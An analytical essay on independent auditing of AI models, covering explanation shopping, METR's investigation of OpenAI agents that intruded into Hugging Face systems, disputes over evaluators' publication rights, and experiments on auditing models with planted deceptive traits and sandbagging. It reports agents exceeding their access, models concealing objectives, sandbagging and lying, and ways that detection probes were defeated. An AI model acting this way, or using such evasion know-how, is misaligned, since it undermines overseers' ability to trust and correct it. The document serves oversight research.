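Explanation shopping is more like choosing among honest auditors than like falsifying a reading. A company that expects its auditor to express doubts about its accounts can look for another who might not. Earlier researchers had found that companies did not generally get better reports after switching, which suggested that such shopping failed. Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, argued that this was the wrong comparison. Companies that switch are often in worse shape than those that don't, so a company's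 new report should be compared with the one it would have received if it had stayed.

An invented case shows the difference.

| | Chance of a bad report if it stays | Chance of a bad report if it switches | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled company | 70% | 60% | Switches |
| Healthier company | 40% | 55% | Stays |

Companies that switched would get bad reports 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for companies that stayed. Switching would look useless or even harmful, although each company had made the choice that lowered its own risk.

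Lennox used data on British companies to estimate how likely each was to get a bad report if it changed auditors and if it kept the same one. He found that companies would have received bad reports more often if they had made the opposite choice, and concluded that opinion-shopping worked. He had to estimate what would have happened under the choice each company didn't make, so the result depends on how well his statistical model predicts what auditors would have written. He also inferred opinion-shopping from its results, without observing anyone's motives.

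A developer choosing an explanation method can shop for a favorable result more easily than these companies could. It can run a second method and look at the result, instead of having to guess what a new auditor will write. Changing a reference group may also take only a few minutes and leave no public trace, unlike changing auditors, which costs money and attracts attention. The financial auditors in the study were formally independent of their clients, but shopping still worked because the clients could choose among them. A bank could likewise pick an independent auditor for the method she usually uses.

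But developers may have less incentive to steer AI audits than companies have to steer financial ones. A bad audit opinion on a company's accounts can immediately alarm its lenders and investors. An unfavourable SHAP chart has seldom had such consequences, though it might if regulators began to rely on explanations.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, which runs an online lending platform, publicly disagreed with its monitor about method. The platform's model has used applicants' education as well as their finances. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that the platform could charge graduates of a historically Black university more than similar graduates of other universities. That December the group, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and Upstart agreed that Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, would review the company's lending as an independent monitor.

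Relman Colfax tested the model and found that it approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants. It then looked for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that would serve the lender's purposes about as well with a smaller gap in approvals. Relman Colfax and Upstart could not agree on how to decide whether an alternative was accurate enough. Relman Colfax wanted to allow for statistical uncertainty in measuring accuracy, so that a fairer model could qualify even if it scored slightly lower. Upstart objected to treating a model with lower measured accuracy as a workable substitute.

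Suppose the current model has an AUC of 0.700, a fairer alternative has 0.697, and repeated tests of the same model vary by 0.005 in either direction. The monitor could accept the alternative because the difference is within the normal variation. The lender could reject it because the best estimate is still a loss, and small losses add up over many loans. Both methods were defensible, and each led to the conclusion its side might have been expected to prefer.

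The monitorship ended in March 2024 with a fourth report that recorded an impasse. The monitor's independence had not given it the power to decide the method. Upstart did not hide the dispute, and because the reports were public, readers could judge both arguments. That is better than a report containing only the method one side preferred. However, the dispute concerned a behavioural test, not an explanation method.

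### What OpenAI's investigators could see

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

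| Matter | Terms | Who had control |
|---|---|---|
| Dates covered | 26 June to 13 July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, including one that OpenAI added | Both sides, by agreement |
| Time on site | Six days, of which two were in the original plan | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Data | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a shared cache | OpenAI supplied them, partly on request |
| Main model involved | No access to query it | OpenAI |
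| Analysis | Searches, classifications and samples of the data | The investigators |
| Costs | No fee, but about $400,000 in free computing credits | OpenAI paid for the computing |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | OpenAI, though the investigators could disclose the terms |

OpenAI decided which records the investigators had, though they could choose how to analyse them. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. The investigators checked the new set by trying to trace each of 100 randomly chosen messages from the incident to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

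The investigators substantially revised and expanded the report after each return visit. The first draft would therefore have given readers a different picture of the incident, even though the investigators and their freedom to choose methods were the same. OpenAI's readiness to provide more data is evidence that it had not chosen the first set to mislead them.

Six of the seven questions resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post on investigating such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out how effective OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were. The short time available could explain these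 omissions, but they removed several of the questions whose answers could have harmed OpenAI most.

OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Without the model, the investigators had to rely on what the agents had written down. They could not repeat a task with different instructions to see whether the behaviour changed, or apply interpretability tools.

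There was too much of this for three people to read, so the investigators had instances of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, analyse most of it, even though about 5 percent of the agents in the incident ran on that model. They reported that it made errors they did not notice for some time and often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. They also could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

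OpenAI limited the published report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages in a private version, so they paraphrased some of these for publication. The investigators were free to say whether redactions mattered, and they stated that, except where noted, none had removed anything important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

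The investigators wrote in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. They had taken no fee, so their concern shows that evaluators can feel pressure from a developer without depending on it for money, because they need its permission to do the next investigation.

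Critics objected to the short visits, the narrow questions and OpenAI's control over publication, and some thought the investigation should not count as independent. Others looked at personal ties. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Researchers and companies also told Curi that the field is small and that former employees of the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

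Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, called OpenAI's cooperation "an excellent precedent" in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The return visits give this view some support, and so does the level of detail about the terms, without which critics would have had much less to object to. Henry Papadatos, who heads SaferAI, took a middle position when he discussed voluntary incident reporting with Curi. He thought the companies were doing a good thing, but that their goodwill was not a sufficient basis for it.

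### The dispute over publication

In public statements in September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But in private, both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

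The companies feared that embedded evaluators could take secrets to competitors. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from being embedded at two companies at once. Watching evaluators would protect secrets, but an evaluator may investigate less freely when the developer can see which methods she tries and what she finds. Another person told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risks.

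Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises Reuters' account that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still asking for strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic responded that this did not describe all its relationships. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators until they knew its models better. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, only to remove secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

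The companies' responses settle only part of the dispute. An evaluator is most likely to depend on a company's goodwill when the relationship is new, which is when Anthropic would have the most control. OpenAI's approach is better for a reader, who at least learns that something is missing. Neither response covers methods that the evaluator could not use because the company withheld the necessary data.

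On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to its own employees', a form of embedded evaluation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. It also explains that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators would study it and give the public their evidence and reasoning. The public must therefore trust the evaluator where it cannot check the evidence.

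### Whose evidence METR reviewed at Anthropic

METR's earlier work at Anthropic depended heavily on material the company supplied. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the non-public evidence consisted of existing documents, written answers to questions and interviews with staff. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

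In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research was low, citing a survey of its own staff as part of its evidence. In May, METR (2026) replied that the survey gave little evidence about the risk and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR therefore influenced how Anthropic supported its claim, much as a bank's validators are supposed to do through effective challenge. But Anthropic had chosen the survey, and METR could object to it only afterwards.

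In October METR also reviewed a section about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, in Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had therefore selected all the evidence specific to the review. The reviewers could judge whether that evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion, but they could not find out what the company had left out.

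They thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models' abilities were still limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had a more favourable impression, even if every statement in it was true.

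Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, under terms that predated METR's new access. The review was critical, but Anthropic allowed it without redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions before publication. This is a point in Anthropic's favour, though it doesn't show how developers use such vetoes in general, since the public would not normally see a blocked review.

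METR had much better access for two assessments that it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The second, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

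The same subject shows how a developer can choose between two true descriptions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the overall speed-up had passed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

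A speed-up of 1.97 is less than two, so the public statement was accurate on that figure. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which is a reason for cautious wording. Even so, "roughly two" would have given most readers a different impression. Only someone who had seen the private version could point this out, so access was more useful here than a free choice of method would have been.

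### Secrecy, haste and habit

Most of what these companies did has at least one innocent explanation. Confidentiality explains many of the redactions. In March, after reading five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged that disclosing them would put the company at some disadvantage without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. METR also assessed four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and found no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those noted in the report. The November redactions were more serious because they covered the most informative evidence, but the stated reason could still be true, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to its rivals.

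Haste can also distort what an auditor sees. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It used AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and it reported three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it came across a set the search had missed and found a fourth incident there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a further search of some 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases as severe. The hurried method had made the first count too low, and preparing for an outside review helped to correct it. Anthropic reported the error itself, which a company trying to hide incidents would have been unlikely to do.

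Habit is the most likely innocent explanation for a developer's choice of explanation method, given how arbitrarily practitioners chose in the study by Krishna and colleagues. A developer that always uses SHAP may never have seen a less favourable alternative. For frontier models, there is often no standard method, so a developer that uses a weak one may have nothing much better. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, argues that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026) also observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

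SE Gyges (2026) is less charitable, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic to act as a check on it, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. To Gyges, presenting this arrangement as meaningful oversight looks like an attempt to avoid oversight. METR has itself disclosed most of the facts about its dependence. The inference about Anthropic's motive is much weaker, because a company that sincerely wanted outside scrutiny would also have to start with the few organisations able to provide it.

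Motives are easier to infer from many decisions than from one. A developer choosing out of habit or haste should sometimes pick methods that hurt it, while one steering deliberately should mostly pick methods that help it. In Gujarat, the false readings gathered just below the legal limit, which careless measurement would not have produced. Researchers could look for a similar pattern in explanations if developers kept logs of every method they ran. For each audit, they would check whether the reported result was more favourable than the median of the reasonable alternatives. If developers chose without regard to the results, and no popular method was generally flattering, the reported result would be more favourable about half the time. The chance of this happening in at least 15 of 20 independent audits would be only about 2 percent.

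A claim that redactions protect company secrets would need a different test, because a company protecting its secrets has no reason to treat alarming ones differently from reassuring ones. An evaluator with access to the unredacted material could classify each removed passage by whether it made the company look better or worse, then publish the totals without revealing the contents. METR already states whether redactions mattered to its conclusions. If it also published these totals, readers could see whether the missing evidence tended to favour the developer.

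## Whether an outsider can choose well and check what it is given

An independent auditor has little reason to flatter a developer, but she may pick a method that misses the problem or accept answers she cannot check. Researchers have tested how well outsiders do by setting up audits with known answers and varying what the auditor could see and which tools she had.

### Access, queries and computing power

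The broadest of these studies, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026), varied three resources at once: access to the model, the number of queries, and the auditor's computing power.

At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's output. The next level added the raw score behind the output or, for a language model, a summary of the probabilities it gave to the words in its reply. Further levels added the activity of the model's hidden layers, starting near the output and working back towards the input.

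The auditor was a probe, a small neural network that Goyal and colleagues trained on examples with known answers and then tested on new ones. The size of the probe represented the auditor's computing power. They trained probes for every combination of the three resources on three tasks.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Size of probe (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average outcomes | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
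| Detect a response that belongs to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 replies per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

For the fairness gap, queries and computing power mattered more than access. A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

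This is what one would expect, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Suppose a bank's model approves about half of all applicants, and an auditor submits applications from 50 women and 50 men. The standard error of the gap she measures is

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10

or 10 percentage points. With 5,000 women and 5,000 men, it falls to 1 point. Black-box access is therefore enough for this question, and a bank that capped her queries would hinder her more than one that hid the model's internals. The result on computing power may not carry over to human auditors. The probe had to learn from examples how to estimate a gap, whereas a person would just subtract one average from the other.

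The second task tested whether the probe could detect dishonesty, in which a developer answers an auditor's query with a response that does not belong to that query. Goyal and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the probe ranked false responses above genuine ones. When the probe saw only yes-or-no outputs, its AUC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters it had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

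An auditor who sees only yes-or-no outputs could therefore analyse them however she liked and still miss the substitution, unless she knew something about the right answers from another source. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has such knowledge. She might have her own records of past borrowers, including who repaid, and submit them to the bank's model. If the answers look fair but predict repayment much worse than a working credit model should, she has reason to doubt that they come from the model the bank uses for its customers.

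However, the auditor has to keep secret the records she will compare the developer's answers with. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a developer who knows what those records contain can always find answers that look both fair and honest, provided that at least one fair model would seem plausible to her. With black-box access, her freedom to choose the cases and keep part of that choice secret can therefore matter more than her freedom to choose an explanation method.

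### Familiar and unfamiliar lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used replies from the language models Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Each model was asked whether simple statements were true, such as whether Bishkek is a city, and was sometimes instructed to deceive the user. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table shows the average AUC of the largest probes across the four models.

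| Replies to learn from | Reply text only | Plus word probabilities | Plus one layer near the output | Plus five earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Most of the benefit of access came from the first hidden layer the probe could read. An auditor at the lowest AI Assurance Level, who has only black-box access, would be limited to the first column or two.

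The need for access also depended on the model. With 3,000 replies and a fairly small probe, the reply text alone gave an AUC of 0.91 for Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral. A regulator that tested only Gemma to decide how much access auditors need would set the requirement too low for Mistral.

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on three types of lie that were not in the probes' training data. In the first, a model claimed not to know the answer to a question when the user had stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it gave such a user a different answer from its usual one. In the third, it misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones.

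More access did not always help probes detect the new lies. When the models answered users with a harmful purpose differently from usual, the AUC fell from 0.57 with word probabilities to 0.49 with all the layers for Llama, and from 0.56 to 0.47 for Mistral. But when Qwen denied knowing something, the AUC rose from 0.63 with text alone to 0.87 with full access. For probes that could read hidden layers, more training data slightly lowered the average AUC on new lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra detail lets a probe specialise in the lies it was trained on.

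An auditor may pick a lie detector that has an excellent record but works only on the kinds of lies its makers collected. Full access to the model doesn't remove this risk. She needs to know what kind of lie she is looking for, or test the detector on several kinds before relying on it.

### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and developers could bargain over resources. On a graph of audit quality, a line can join all the combinations of resources that give equally good results. The line shows how much of one resource makes up for the loss of another, which they call an exchange rate.

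In the lie detection task, for example, the largest probes reached an average AUC of about 0.81 with either the text of 560 replies or the text and word probabilities of 300 replies. A developer that wanted to keep the word probabilities confidential could instead give the auditor about 260 more replies, and she would get the same AUC.

Extra replies generally did not make up for a lack of access to the hidden layers. On average, 3,000 replies without any hidden layer gave an AUC of 0.90, while 100 replies with one gave 0.92. For Mistral, however, enough extra replies with word probabilities did make up for the missing layers. In the task on substituted responses, no number of queries could make up for seeing only yes-or-no outputs.

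An auditor could not work out an exchange rate during an audit, because that requires full access and known answers. Researchers would have to estimate it beforehand on similar models, and the existing estimates may not carry over to real audits. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and three small hidden layers, and were trained on simulated data. The language models were real, but their replies came from a benchmark.

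The probes are also a crude substitute for auditors, who can follow up a suspicious answer or change their approach. Better methods might achieve more with the same resources. But in the lie detection task, logistic regression did about as well as the best probes almost everywhere, which suggests that the choice of classifier mattered much less than what it had access to. The study shows what auditors could achieve with different resources, but not whether they would choose their methods well.

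### Checking explanations from outside

An auditor who receives explanations from a developer also needs to know whether they describe the model correctly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculated how many cases she needs to check this if she sees only decisions and their explanations. Customers who pooled their refusal letters would also have only decisions and explanations to work from.

A local explanation gives a simple rule that is supposed to match the model within some region of similar cases. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that its model refuses people with an income between $20,000 and $22,000, two recent missed payments and less than three years in their job. To check this, an auditor needs other applicants who fit the description, so she can see whether the bank refused them too.

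If the description covers a share λ of all applicants, a random sample of n applicants will contain about nλ of them. To find m suitable applicants, she therefore needs about

n = m/λ

cases. If one applicant in 1,000 fits and she wants ten for comparison, she needs about 10,000 decisions. Each explanation has its own region, so a small region makes the check expensive even when the rule itself is simple.

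The region an explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of inputs grows. If the inputs are independent and each explanation covers half of the applicants on every input, then with d inputs it covers (1/2)^d of all applicants.

| Inputs | Share of applicants covered | Cases needed to find ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 320 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | About 10,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | About 10 million |
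| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | About 11 billion |

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor cannot, in general, save effort by combining a little evidence from each of many regions. Unless the number of cases grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, any procedure she uses will misjudge the explanations' overall accuracy at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. They also give a procedure that needs roughly that many cases.

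These are worst cases, and explanations that cover large groups in a table with few inputs are much easier to check. The proofs don't cover SHAP, because a SHAP explanation has no clear region in which it is supposed to hold. For the methods they cover, the check can expose a wrong explanation but not explanation shopping.

The auditor can check explanations much better if she can submit her own cases to the model. She can then invent ten applicants who fit the bank's description, instead of waiting for ten to turn up among thousands. If the rule were wrong for a quarter of such people, and her invented applicants were typical of them, the model's decisions would match the rule for all ten only about 6 percent of the time. If she can't submit cases, her right to choose how to check the explanations is nearly useless once each explanation covers only a small range of cases.

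### Language models with planted traits

To test whether auditors choose and use tools well, researchers train a language model to have an unwanted trait and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four human teams examined a model that had been trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not.

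This fits the argument that an auditor's choice of method matters little without access. But only one team worked without access, so it could also have failed because it was less skilled or unlucky.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a similar contest over sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. One team trained five models, some to sandbag and others to serve as decoys. A second team tried ten methods of telling them apart. Reading transcripts and asking the models to admit to sandbagging largely failed. Probes on the models' internal activity helped at first, until the first team found ways to set off false alarms.

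Further training was the best way to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, and a single example from the relevant test was enough every time. But this training also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. The Institute points out that the promising methods require more access than outside evaluators often get.

Sheshadri and colleagues made a much larger comparison. They planted 14 traits, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3. For each trait, they trained four models in different ways to have it and not to confess it, making 56 models in all.

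The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model far behind the best ones of late 2026. It could always talk to the audited model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool, which it could use or ignore. It then made ten guesses at the trait and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set-up. The table shows some of the results.

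| What the agent had | Runs in which it found the trait |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in which the model continues a plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply for it | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

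The three best tools need only inputs and outputs, but they did well only when a second AI model wrote many varied inputs, ran them all and gave the agent the results. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same tools scored between 34.5 and 35.0 percent, no better than conversation.

Interpretability and other white-box tools helped with some models. In the group easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. When the researchers used a stronger method of training models not to confess, these tools did worse than conversation by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points.

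Black-box tools did best in this comparison but failed in the contest over sandbagging, probably because the auditors were looking for different things. A model that tends to flatter users will do so if an auditor tries enough prompts, but a model that hides an ability can give the same answers as one that lacks it, in which case reading more answers does not help. An auditor should therefore consider whether the trait she is worried about would ever show in the model's replies before she gives up white-box access for more queries.

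### When the auditor has the right tool and still fails

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good tools often failed to help the agent partly because it ignored them. In two thirds of the runs where it had text completion without help, it never used the tool.

Some tools distracted the agent. After reading the Petri reports, it questioned the model only about a third as often as without them, and in half of those runs it used the questions to test ideas from the reports. It found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with conversation alone, but in only 37 with Petri. The change meant to increase honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

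The agent also misread good evidence. One planted trait was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another model, a sparse autoencoder pointed to AI regulation, and the agent followed the lead and found the trait in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool.

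Choosing a suitable method is only part of the skill an auditor needs. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their interpretability tools in several stages before the agent could use it, and refined their designs on 12 of the models. A developer that had done the same work on its own models could provide a better tool than an inexperienced auditor could build during a short audit.

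Some rough arithmetic shows when that would justify leaving the choice to the developer. Suppose the developer's well-prepared tool finds a hidden trait 58 percent of the time and the auditor's unprepared one 35 percent, as with text completion. Suppose also that a developer that wanted to hide the trait would choose a tool that finds it only 22 percent of the time. If q is the chance that the developer does this, its choice leads to more discoveries on average as long as

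58(1 − q) + 22q > 35

which is true when q is below about 0.64. The developer's choice is therefore better for problems that would surprise the developer too, since it then has no reason to pick a weak tool. It is much riskier for problems the developer already knows about and would like to hide. None of these experiments included a developer choosing tools for an auditor, so nobody has measured q.

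An auditor can reduce the risk by trying the developer's tool on models with planted traits before using it in the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues have released such models, which auditors can also use to test their skill with their own tools. A good score would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the researchers planted each trait with narrow, deliberate training, and a trait that emerged by accident in a frontier model might be harder to find.
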